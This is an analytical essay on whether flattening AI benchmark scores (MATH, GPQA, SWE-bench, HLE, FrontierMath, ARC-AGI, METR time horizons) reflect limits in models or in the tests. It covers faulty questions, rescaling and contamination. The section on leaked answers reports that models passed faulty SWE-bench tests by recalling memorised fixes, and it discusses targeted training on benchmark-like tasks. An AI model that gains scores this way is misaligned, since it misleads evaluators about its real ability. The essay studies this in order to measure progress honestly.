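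Scores on the MATH benchmark approached 100% during 2024. The first models tested on it, in 2021, solved only 6.9% of its problems. GPT-4o solved 60.3% in May 2024, o1 94.8% in December and o3-mini 97.9% in January 2025. The effect of reasoning training is even clearer on the harder AIME, a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the 2024 exam, o1-preview 44.6% and o1 74.4%. Later results come from other sets of problems, so they are not directly comparable. AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 87.2% on a mock AIME in August 2025. On MathArena, which tests models on new contests soon after they take place, the best score rose from about 83% in November 2025 to 97% in December.

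Scores on GPQA Diamond had more room to rise. The best score rose by 48.9 points in 2024, passing the 81% that human experts achieved, and then by only 5.5 points in 2025. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 93.2% in December 2025, and LLM Reference, using Epoch AI's data, lists Gemini 4 at 96.4% in October 2026. The test has 198 questions, so the gain in 2025 was about 11 more correct answers, and the gain in 2026 was about six. The best models can differ by less than one question. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, just below Gemini 4.

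Progress in the same series looks faster when measured by the share of wrong answers, which fell from 61% to 12% in 2024, to 7% in 2025 and to under 4% in 2026. That share still nearly halved in each of the last two periods.

SWE-bench is harder to interpret. The best score rose from 4.4% at the end of 2023 to 71.7% a year later, then by only about five points in 2025. Stanford HAI gives 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March, about 72.8% for GPT-5 in August, and 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. GPT-5 scored about one point higher than the result announced for o3 eight months earlier. Scores flattened while more than a quarter of the problems were still unsolved.

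Some of these scores are not strictly comparable. A model works on SWE-bench through an agent, a program that lets it read files and run code, and companies use different agents. The 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from a leaderboard on which every model uses the same agent. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 75.6% there, although it is five points higher on Epoch AI's index. Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% of a human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, whereas the scores above are percentages of problems solved.

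Developers later moved on to other coding tests. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes no SWE-bench Verified score. It lists a score of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line. The best score on version 2.0 was 77.3% early in 2026, so a chart that joined the two versions would make AI appear to get worse.

### The newer tests

Low starting scores on the newer tests were partly intentional. HLE's makers tried each question on existing models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. Some of the first gains were therefore easy, because a model can fail a question by bad luck and get it right on the next attempt. But luck cannot explain a rise from 8.8% to 38.3% in about a year. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) described this as a 30% improvement, but the score rose by about 30 percentage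 points, to more than four times its starting value. VentureBeat reports 2,500 questions in the exam and Stanford HAI reports 2,700, so the scores may not all refer to the same set.

In 2026, companies mostly reported HLE scores for models with tools, such as web search, which are not comparable with the earlier scores. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 58.7% in March and Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7% in April. The best score in OpenAI's September comparison was only slightly higher, at 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra, which was close to 100% on several other tests, got 57.2%, the same as GPT-5.5 Pro in April. The top score was nearly flat for about five months while models still got about a third of the questions wrong, perhaps partly because some of those questions are faulty.

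Test conditions mattered even more on FrontierMath. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best of six models solved 2% of the problems. The next month, OpenAI announced 25.2% for o3. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the smaller o3-mini solved 32% when OpenAI let it use a Python tool but 11% in Epoch AI's test. In a comment on the post, someone involved in Epoch AI's testing noted that OpenAI had published two scores for each model, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. The higher scores might reflect extreme amounts of computing, tools or a majority vote over many answers. About 10% is therefore the fairer figure to compare with the original 2%, which still makes it a fivefold rise within weeks.

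In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected 12 problems in the hardest tier and removed 7. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the changes across all tiers raised scores but left the models in roughly the same order.

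By a rough calculation, the corrections could account for about 20 points of the 66-point rise from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, with real improvement accounting for the rest. The published percentages fit 15 correct answers out of 48 for GPT-5.2 Pro on the old version and 40 out of 41 for GPT-6 Astra on the new one. If no model could get credit for the 19 faulty problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 29 sound ones, or 52%. If it had done equally well on the corrected problems, it would have scored 52% on the new version too, about 20 points higher than on the old one.

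Scores on the corrected version alone also rose fast. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) gives about 75% for GPT-5.5, released in April, and 88% for Claude Fable 5 in June. GPT-6 Astra followed with 97.6% in September. OpenAI's support for FrontierMath might raise doubts about its own models' results, but Anthropic's model did almost as well. Also in September, Epoch AI announced a successor in *AI in math*, with 68 problems that no one had solved as of August.

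Scores rose most steeply on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3% in May 2025. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public with no special training solved each puzzle. In early December, ARC Prize (2025), the organization behind the test, listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with 37.6%. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% that same month, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% in September, and Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 95.8% for its successor in November (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

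The cost per task varied greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per task, while the winner of ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20. Extra software can also raise scores. GPT-5.2 scored 72.9% in a system that repeatedly refined its answers, well above GPT-5.2 Pro on its own. The setup made an even larger difference on the next version of the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. The higher-scoring run was also cheaper, at $19,000 against $26,000.

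ARC-AGI-1 shows that benchmark scores can rise sharply after years of slow progress. The best score was 20% in 2020 and 33% four years later. Stanford HAI reports that researchers blamed the slow progress on too much emphasis on making models larger. o3 then scored 75.7%, and reached 87.5% with more computing than the benchmark's $10,000 budget allowed. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 98.5%.

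### When did each series slow down?

Since every score must flatten as it nears 100%, what matters is whether the different series slowed at the same time.

| Benchmark | Fastest rise in these data | Small increments since | Score by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | before 2024 | before 2024 | 86% |
| MATH | May to December 2024 | December 2024 | 95% |
| GPQA Diamond | 2024 | December 2024 | 88% |
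| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | December 2024 | 72% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 to February 2026 | February 2026 | 85% |
| HLE | 2025 to April 2026 | April 2026 | 65% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 2025 to September 2026 | September 2026 | 98% |

Growth in the best scores on three of the older benchmarks began to slow in December 2024, only weeks after press reports that AI progress had hit a wall. In 2025, however, the best HLE score doubled twice, and the best ARC-AGI-2 score doubled slightly more than four times between May and December. The older three alone would have given good reason to think that progress had slowed sharply that year, but if models had generally stopped improving, scores on HLE and ARC-AGI-2 should have stalled too. SWE-bench is the least clear case, because its scores began to slow much further below the maximum than those on MATH or GPQA did.

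*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay from March 2026, argues from these charts that benchmark scores follow a sigmoid. It responds to Ethan Mollick, a management professor who had fitted exponential curves to four benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, Mollick's curve was above the scores of the latest eight models. On HLE, it was too high for the earliest and latest models and too low for those in between. The essay's author thought a straight line would fit HLE about as well, but acknowledged that a firm verdict was difficult with only nine scores.

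The author is right that an exponential poorly describes a score that cannot exceed 100%. The author estimates that Mollick's curve for HLE would reach 100% in early 2027, which looks even less likely after scores stalled near 65% in mid-2026. The essay also treats the levelling scores as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly, but the case for that is much weaker. The record on ARC-AGI-2 had jumped to 85% only a month before the essay appeared.

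Epoch AI examined a related complaint, that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It could not use the same benchmarks for both comparisons because most of those on which GPT-3 had scored meaningfully were saturated before GPT-5 came out. It therefore compared each pair of models on benchmarks that were widely cited at the time and that the older model had struggled with. Scores rose dramatically in both comparisons. Because these benchmarks left plenty of room for improvement, the results cannot show that the two steps were equally large, but they are evidence against the idea that GPT-5 was barely better than GPT-4.

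### The pause before September 2024

The clearest general pause came before the debate about whether AI had hit a wall. At the start of 2024, GPT-4 still held the best GPQA score in Stanford HAI's series, at 38.8%. On Epoch AI's index, the leading model of February 2024, Claude 3 Opus, was only 0.3 points above GPT-4, which was almost a year older. Saturated benchmarks cannot explain this, since GPQA had plenty of room for higher scores and the index has no maximum. However, the estimates are rough. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the index could have missed a modest improvement.

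Scores began to rise again in the spring. GPT-4o reached 50.6% on GPQA in May 2024, and o1-preview reached 73.3% in September. The best score on the index rose by 3.5 points from February to June and by another 12.7 points by December, when OpenAI released o1. The pause on public tests had therefore ended months before the November 2024 reports, though those reports were largely about unreleased models.

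## When a score flattens, has the model or the test reached its limit?

Unlike the pause of early 2024, the later flattening on MMLU, MATH and GPQA happened near the top of each test, so the raw scores cannot show whether the models had slowed. Rescaling the scores can partly correct for this. How well it works depends on how many questions are sound, whether the models had already seen the answers, and whether the test still has enough hard tasks.

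### Equal steps in ability

The usual way to rescale a score is to convert it to log-odds. If p is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction in brackets is the odds, or the number of right answers for each wrong one. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the log-odds of a score equal α(C − D), so they rise by the same amount for each unit of capability, whatever score the model starts from.

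A model that improves from 90% to 95% goes from 9 right answers per wrong one to 19, and its log-odds rise from 2.20 to 2.94. The same increase in log-odds would take a model from 50% to about 68%, so five points near the top represent as much improvement as 18 points in the middle. The table below applies this increase five times, first on a test with no faulty questions and then on one where 10% are faulty and no model gets credit for them.

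| Equal steps in ability | Score, all questions sound | Score, 10% of questions faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 81.7% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 90.4% | 81.4% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 87.9% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the model was still failing 12% of the test and had almost stopped improving. Converting these scores to log-odds would not help much. The last step would be 0.19 instead of 0.75, so steady progress would seem to have slowed to a quarter of its earlier pace.

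Converting real scores to log-odds removes part of the slowdown. The best GPQA Diamond score rose about nine times as much in 2024 as in 2025 in percentage points, but only 3.7 times as much in log-odds. Faulty questions could explain some of the remaining difference. Gemini 4 later scored 96.4%, so at most seven of the test's 198 questions can be faulty, unless models got credit for faulty ones. If seven are faulty, the gain in 2024 would still be about two and a half times the gain in 2025. The logistic formula may not hold exactly near the maximum score, but these scores suggest that progress on graduate-level science questions really was slower in 2025 than in 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

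### Faulty questions

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, based on a review of 5,700 questions from all 57 subjects. The error rate was 57% in virology and 26% in logical fallacies. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, so o3's 93% is about the highest score possible. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, which left it only about 7 points to gain, roughly half the 13.6 points between its score and 100%. The limit is slightly inexact because a model can still match a wrong answer key by luck.

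Faults matter more on SWE-bench Verified, where scores slowed at a much lower level. Its 500 problems come from only 12 projects, and models cannot see the tests that check their fixes. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 problems that none of the five best entries on the public leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to the other unsolved problems gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and including problems that only one or two entries had solved raised it to 10%. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

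A later audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct fixes because they differed in some detail from the original programmer's. One test, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never gave. Other tests checked for work the description hadn't asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark described only one but tested for all three.

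The two estimates lead to different conclusions about the plateau. OpenAI's figure amounts to 82 faulty problems, so a model that failed all of them could score no more than about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, so it was almost at that limit. If only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, the limit would be 90% to 95%, and models would still have had much room to improve. OpenAI's figure is the better guide because OpenAI examined more problems and used more reviewers for each. The company had an interest in explaining away a stalled score, but it also had a reason to defend SWE-bench Verified, which it had created.

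The software around the model can also hold scores down. Brand and Denain measured 33% for one version of DeepSeek's R1 model, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% using a different agent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", says that the same models scored significantly higher after a major upgrade to the testing software in February 2026. An analyst who kept using an outdated agent could mistake the agent's limits for the models'.

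### How common is saturation?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks and records 14 properties of each, such as its age, size and how its makers produced the questions. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow, and stagnated when the scores are indistinguishable but well below that limit. If a benchmark has stagnated, the cause may lie in the models.

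To measure this, they compared the best and fifth-best scores on each benchmark:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / expected random error in the difference

If the top five models tie, R is zero and the index S is 1. If the gap between them is much larger than chance would produce, S is close to zero. Akhtar and colleagues counted an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation and found it in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. In 14 of those, S was at least 0.9.

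This does not mean that almost half of the tests had reached their limits, because the researchers used the best score so far in place of the true ceiling, which is unknown for most benchmarks. The best model is always at that substitute ceiling, so the index does not distinguish a test that has reached its limit from models that have stopped improving. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high even when all the scores are low, and that a new kind of model may then make the benchmark useful again. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, for example, were low for years before o3.

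The count of 29 also depends on how the researchers calculated random error. This error normally shrinks as a test gets longer, but some of the benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would have dominated the results. The researchers therefore calculated the error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%, this method treats the test as having 20 questions and gives it an index of 0.79, which counts as highly saturated, whereas using all 400 questions would give 0.01. When the researchers used the full number of questions for every benchmark, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% remained in the same one of the study's five categories.

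Because the order is stable, the comparisons between types of benchmark are more trustworthy than the total.

| Design choice | Did it delay saturation? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of questions by experts | Probably | Less saturation than in other benchmarks of similar age |
| A larger number of questions | Yes | Partly built into the index, which expects less random error on longer tests |
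| Keeping the questions secret | No clear effect | Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private |
| Open-ended answers instead of fixed options | No | 31 open-ended benchmarks compared with 28 others |
| Avoiding questions built from templates | No clear effect | 46 benchmarks without templates compared with 14 with them |
| Including several languages | No, allowing for age | Multilingual benchmarks averaged 33 months old, English-only ones 49 |

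Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, with a share of 54.5% among those over five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, although age had one of the most consistent effects when the researchers considered all the properties together. Many fairly new tests had already stopped separating the best models, so in 2025 a flat line on a popular benchmark was weak evidence of a plateau in AI, even if the benchmark was only a year or two old.

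### When a test without a maximum runs out of tasks

METR's time horizon has no 100% ceiling, but a reliable estimate requires tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. In March 2026, METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When a model succeeded on many of the longest tasks, there was little data beyond its horizon, so the estimate depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve fitted to its results.

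METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it estimated at 11 hours and 59 minutes. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was better than the real one. The standard curve gives a strong model a near-100% success rate on very short tasks, so it can fit a few failures there only by becoming less steep. A less steep curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

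A mistake in METR's own calculations had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. Removing most of the penalty's influence lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would matter.

| Change | Effect on 50% horizons of recent models |
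|---|---|
| Using other plausible curve shapes | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out the publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for other models |
| Treating every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | 10–15% lower |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from no change to 60% lower |
| Drawing a different sample of tasks | Often up to a factor of two in either direction |

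Without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference from its full-suite result came from a handful of machine learning research problems on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Claude Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at similar optimization problems elsewhere, so METR suspects that the gap mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the horizon estimate.

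The published error range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. That spans nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

METR had already tried to fix the shortage in January, when it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The upper limit of the error range for Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the others were estimates. METR later calculated that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are also the most likely to be overestimated, because overestimation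 can be part of why they rank so high.

By February, METR (2026) was calling even the larger suite nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could therefore say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with an error range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to time because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Lee estimates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming someone with a suitable background could spare the month. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones.

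When a test has too few hard tasks, percentage scores bunch together, but METR's estimates spread out. Most of the alternatives METR tested would have lowered its latest estimates. The shortage of hard tasks therefore probably didn't create a false plateau in early 2026, though it could have hidden a real one.

### Leaked answers and targeted training

A benchmark can also hide a slowdown if its questions and answers end up in the training data. Suppose a model can solve 75% of the problems it has never seen, and its successor is no better but has memorized the solutions to a quarter of the test. The successor gets that quarter right, plus 75% of the rest, and scores 81%. That is six points higher than the first model's score, about as much as the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

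SWE-bench Verified was especially likely to appear in training data because everything in it came from public websites. Nearly half of its problems are from one project, the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. To test what three other models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change and the programmer's comment above it, word for word.

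Memorization also helped models pass the faulty tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. The supposed limit of 84% was therefore not strict, and a score in the low 80s could combine real failures with undeserved credit.

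OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in software development and increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The first claim is more convincing than the second. The audit shows that all three models had seen some of the problems, but it does not measure how much this raised their scores. Earlier models probably had some exposure too. Constant exposure would have raised all the scores without creating an upward trend, so exposure could have hidden a slowdown only if it increased from one model to the next. Such an increase is plausible, but OpenAI did not measure it.

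Secrecy prevents direct leaks, but developers can still train models on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that AI companies do this with the kinds of task that METR uses. By its count, an earlier version of METR's suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the best models, so solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning problems, and OpenAI has openly said that it targets such skills in its coding models. The essay argues that progress on METR's chart may not carry over to work that companies have less reason to train for, but it does not accuse them of trying to influence the chart.

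METR partly agrees. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR observed that any task a computer can grade can also serve as training material for reinforcement learning. To avoid overstating real-world ability, an evaluator would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies use themselves. Most models did about equally well on public and private tasks, which offers some reassurance about leaks. But targeted training would improve results on both kinds, so the comparison is little help in detecting it.

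Training of this kind makes models better at the tasks being measured, so a rising score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence of general progress. Memorized answers are worse, because the score can rise without the model getting better at anything.

### Telling the two cases apart

The most useful check is to try a harder test of the same skill. If models have stopped improving at programming, their scores should level off on hard and easy tests alike. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This is strong evidence that the slow gains on SWE-bench Verified were largely due to the test's limits.

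OpenAI's automated review found that 200 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set were broken, and a panel of engineers found 249. A model that failed every broken task could have scored at most 73% by the first count or 66% by the second, but the best model scored 80.3%. Some tests were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass, but there were too few of them to explain the whole difference. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

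The faults still cannot account for the rise. Even if the first model passed no broken tasks and the last one passed all 249, the share of sound tasks solved would have doubled, from 35% to 70%. Leaked solutions might explain part of that increase, though OpenAI found fewer and less serious leaks than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

The questions a model still gets wrong can help show whether the model or the test has reached its limit. If most of them are faulty, the test has little left to measure, whereas failures spread over sound questions point to something the model can't do. An audit should ideally also cover the questions that models get right, to show whether faults are more common among the failures, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only the difficult problems. Repairing the questions and running the models again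 is more decisive. After Epoch AI did this for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of it.

Faulty questions matter even more to anyone who needs high reliability. METR's January note gives the example of a test with 2% of its tasks broken. No model could score above 98%, so the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would be measured as zero for every model.

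When models that differ clearly on other tests get nearly the same score on one, that test can probably no longer separate them. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly below its predecessor, despite being five points ahead on Epoch AI's index. If the leading models scored just as close together on new tests with plenty of sound, unsolved questions, a limit in the models would be the better explanation.

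Humanity's Last Exam is harder to classify. When its top score stalled in 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by almost eight points. That gap is far larger than chance would produce on about 2,500 questions, so the exam could still separate the best models. Faulty questions and differences in the tools the models used may have contributed to the stall. Still, of the flat stretches in the 2026 scores, this one is the most likely to reflect a real, if brief, slowdown on a particular kind of question.

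## What do measures without a fixed maximum show?

The stall on Humanity's Last Exam in 2026 affected one kind of question. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index cover many tasks and have no maximum score, so they are better tests of whether frontier models slowed down overall. Both measures barely moved in the year after GPT-4 came out, then rose quickly from the middle of 2024 and were still rising in 2026.

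### The time-horizon series

The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models. The estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used the enlarged set of 228 tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
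| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| Best public models, new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | – |

Some of these numbers differ from METR's earlier ones. The larger task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% from the original 2 hours and 17 minutes, and lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The 2025 figures are probably a little high because they predate the March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

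GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4, but its horizon was only about half a doubling longer, and the two models' error ranges overlap between 3 and 6.9 minutes. This fits the pause in GPQA scores and in Epoch AI's index over the same months. The horizon then grew twelvefold in the nine months between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than fivefold in the next nine.

### How fast did horizons double?

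Doubling times on this measure got shorter in later periods, whereas slowing progress would have made them longer. The next table compares estimates from four dates, starting with the original paper by Kwa and colleagues.

| Estimate made | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| August 2025 | historical average | 210 days | 3.3 times |
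| August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| August 2025 | 2025 so far | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | recent trend | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The August 2025 estimates come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 fell well short of that, which could disappoint anyone who had expected such a leap, but Greenblatt calculated that horizons were growing around 50% faster than they had historically.

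The doubling time depends on which tasks and models an analyst includes. When METR moved to the larger task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days (error range 107 to 161), and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The period since 2024 also starts near the end of the pause, so it includes the rebound but not the slow months before it.

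Kinniment and colleagues at METR give the latest estimate, about 3.6 months. They also measured horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America notes that models did less well on the update's tasks that involved judgment.

The last rows of the first table don't give a reliable trend because the older task set had too few long tasks. Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, which could suggest a slowdown, but the tasks changed in between and the 12-hour figure was very uncertain. Without the publicly available tasks, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at 7 hours and 11 minutes, and starting from there gives a doubling time of less than five months.

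One forecast shows how easily a single estimate can change people's views. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a middle 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that by March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, this forecast already felt much too conservative to her. She had joined METR by then and did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The 27 hours measured in November is close to her original forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

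### Errors in the human times

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 showed that errors in the human timings affect the horizons far more than the doubling times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling times changed by less than 10%, or at most 11 days for METR's latest estimate.

Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because averaging only the successful attempts leaves out people who would have needed more time. METR had guessed that correcting the human times would lower recent horizons by perhaps 30%, so it is uncertain whether the uncorrected horizons are too low or too high.

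ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test the remaining worry, that stronger people worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, which makes the newest models' horizons too short as well. Correcting this would make growth look faster, so the error is unlikely to have hidden a plateau.

### Is the exponential built into the measure?

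A more basic objection is that METR's method produces the exponential trend. On this argument, models' raw scores on METR's tasks rise roughly in a straight line, and converting them into task lengths turns equal gains in score into doublings of length.

A simplified example shows what is right about this. Suppose a model solves every task up to a certain length and none longer, and that this limit doubles every four months. The table gives the model's scores on two tests. The first has eight tasks, each twice as long as the one before, from 15 minutes to 32 hours. The second has 16 tasks, with lengths of 1 hour, 2 hours, 3 hours and so on up to 16 hours.

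| Longest task solved | Score when task lengths double | Score when task lengths rise by an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 38% | 6% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 13% |
| 4 hours | 63% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 75% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 88% | 100% |

Both columns describe the same model, but its score rises in a straight line on the first test and doubles each time on the second. METR's tasks are more like the first test because they range from seconds to 30 hours, so a steady doubling of the horizon should produce a fairly straight line in the raw scores. That line is no more fundamental than the exponential, because its shape depends on how many tasks of each length the testers chose to include.

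A reply in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* points out that the logistic function is one of many that reasonably describe how success falls with task length, and that the exponential trend appears with the others too. METR's own tests are consistent with this. Other plausible curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%, which is about 0.6 of a doubling, or two months of progress at the latest rate. METR also found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line did.

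The method also does not force the doublings to come at regular intervals. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that the calculation does not use release dates, and they describe the exponential growth as "entirely empirical". If each new generation of models had improved by less than the one before, the method would have shown longer and longer doubling times.

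These replies leave open whether a doubling always stands for the same amount of improvement. Going from 4 minutes to 8 might be much easier for AI developers than going from 4 hours to 8. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced METR's formula with

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log t)

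Here t is the time a task takes a human, α is the model's ability, and β is a slope that all the models share. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that f is a straight line, so each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let f be any smooth curve that never falls, and estimated its shape from the results. Their fuller version also lets each task be harder or easier than its length suggests.

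The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The new method was also better than a straight line at predicting results the researchers had held back, so the flat stretch is unlikely to be an accident of the fit.

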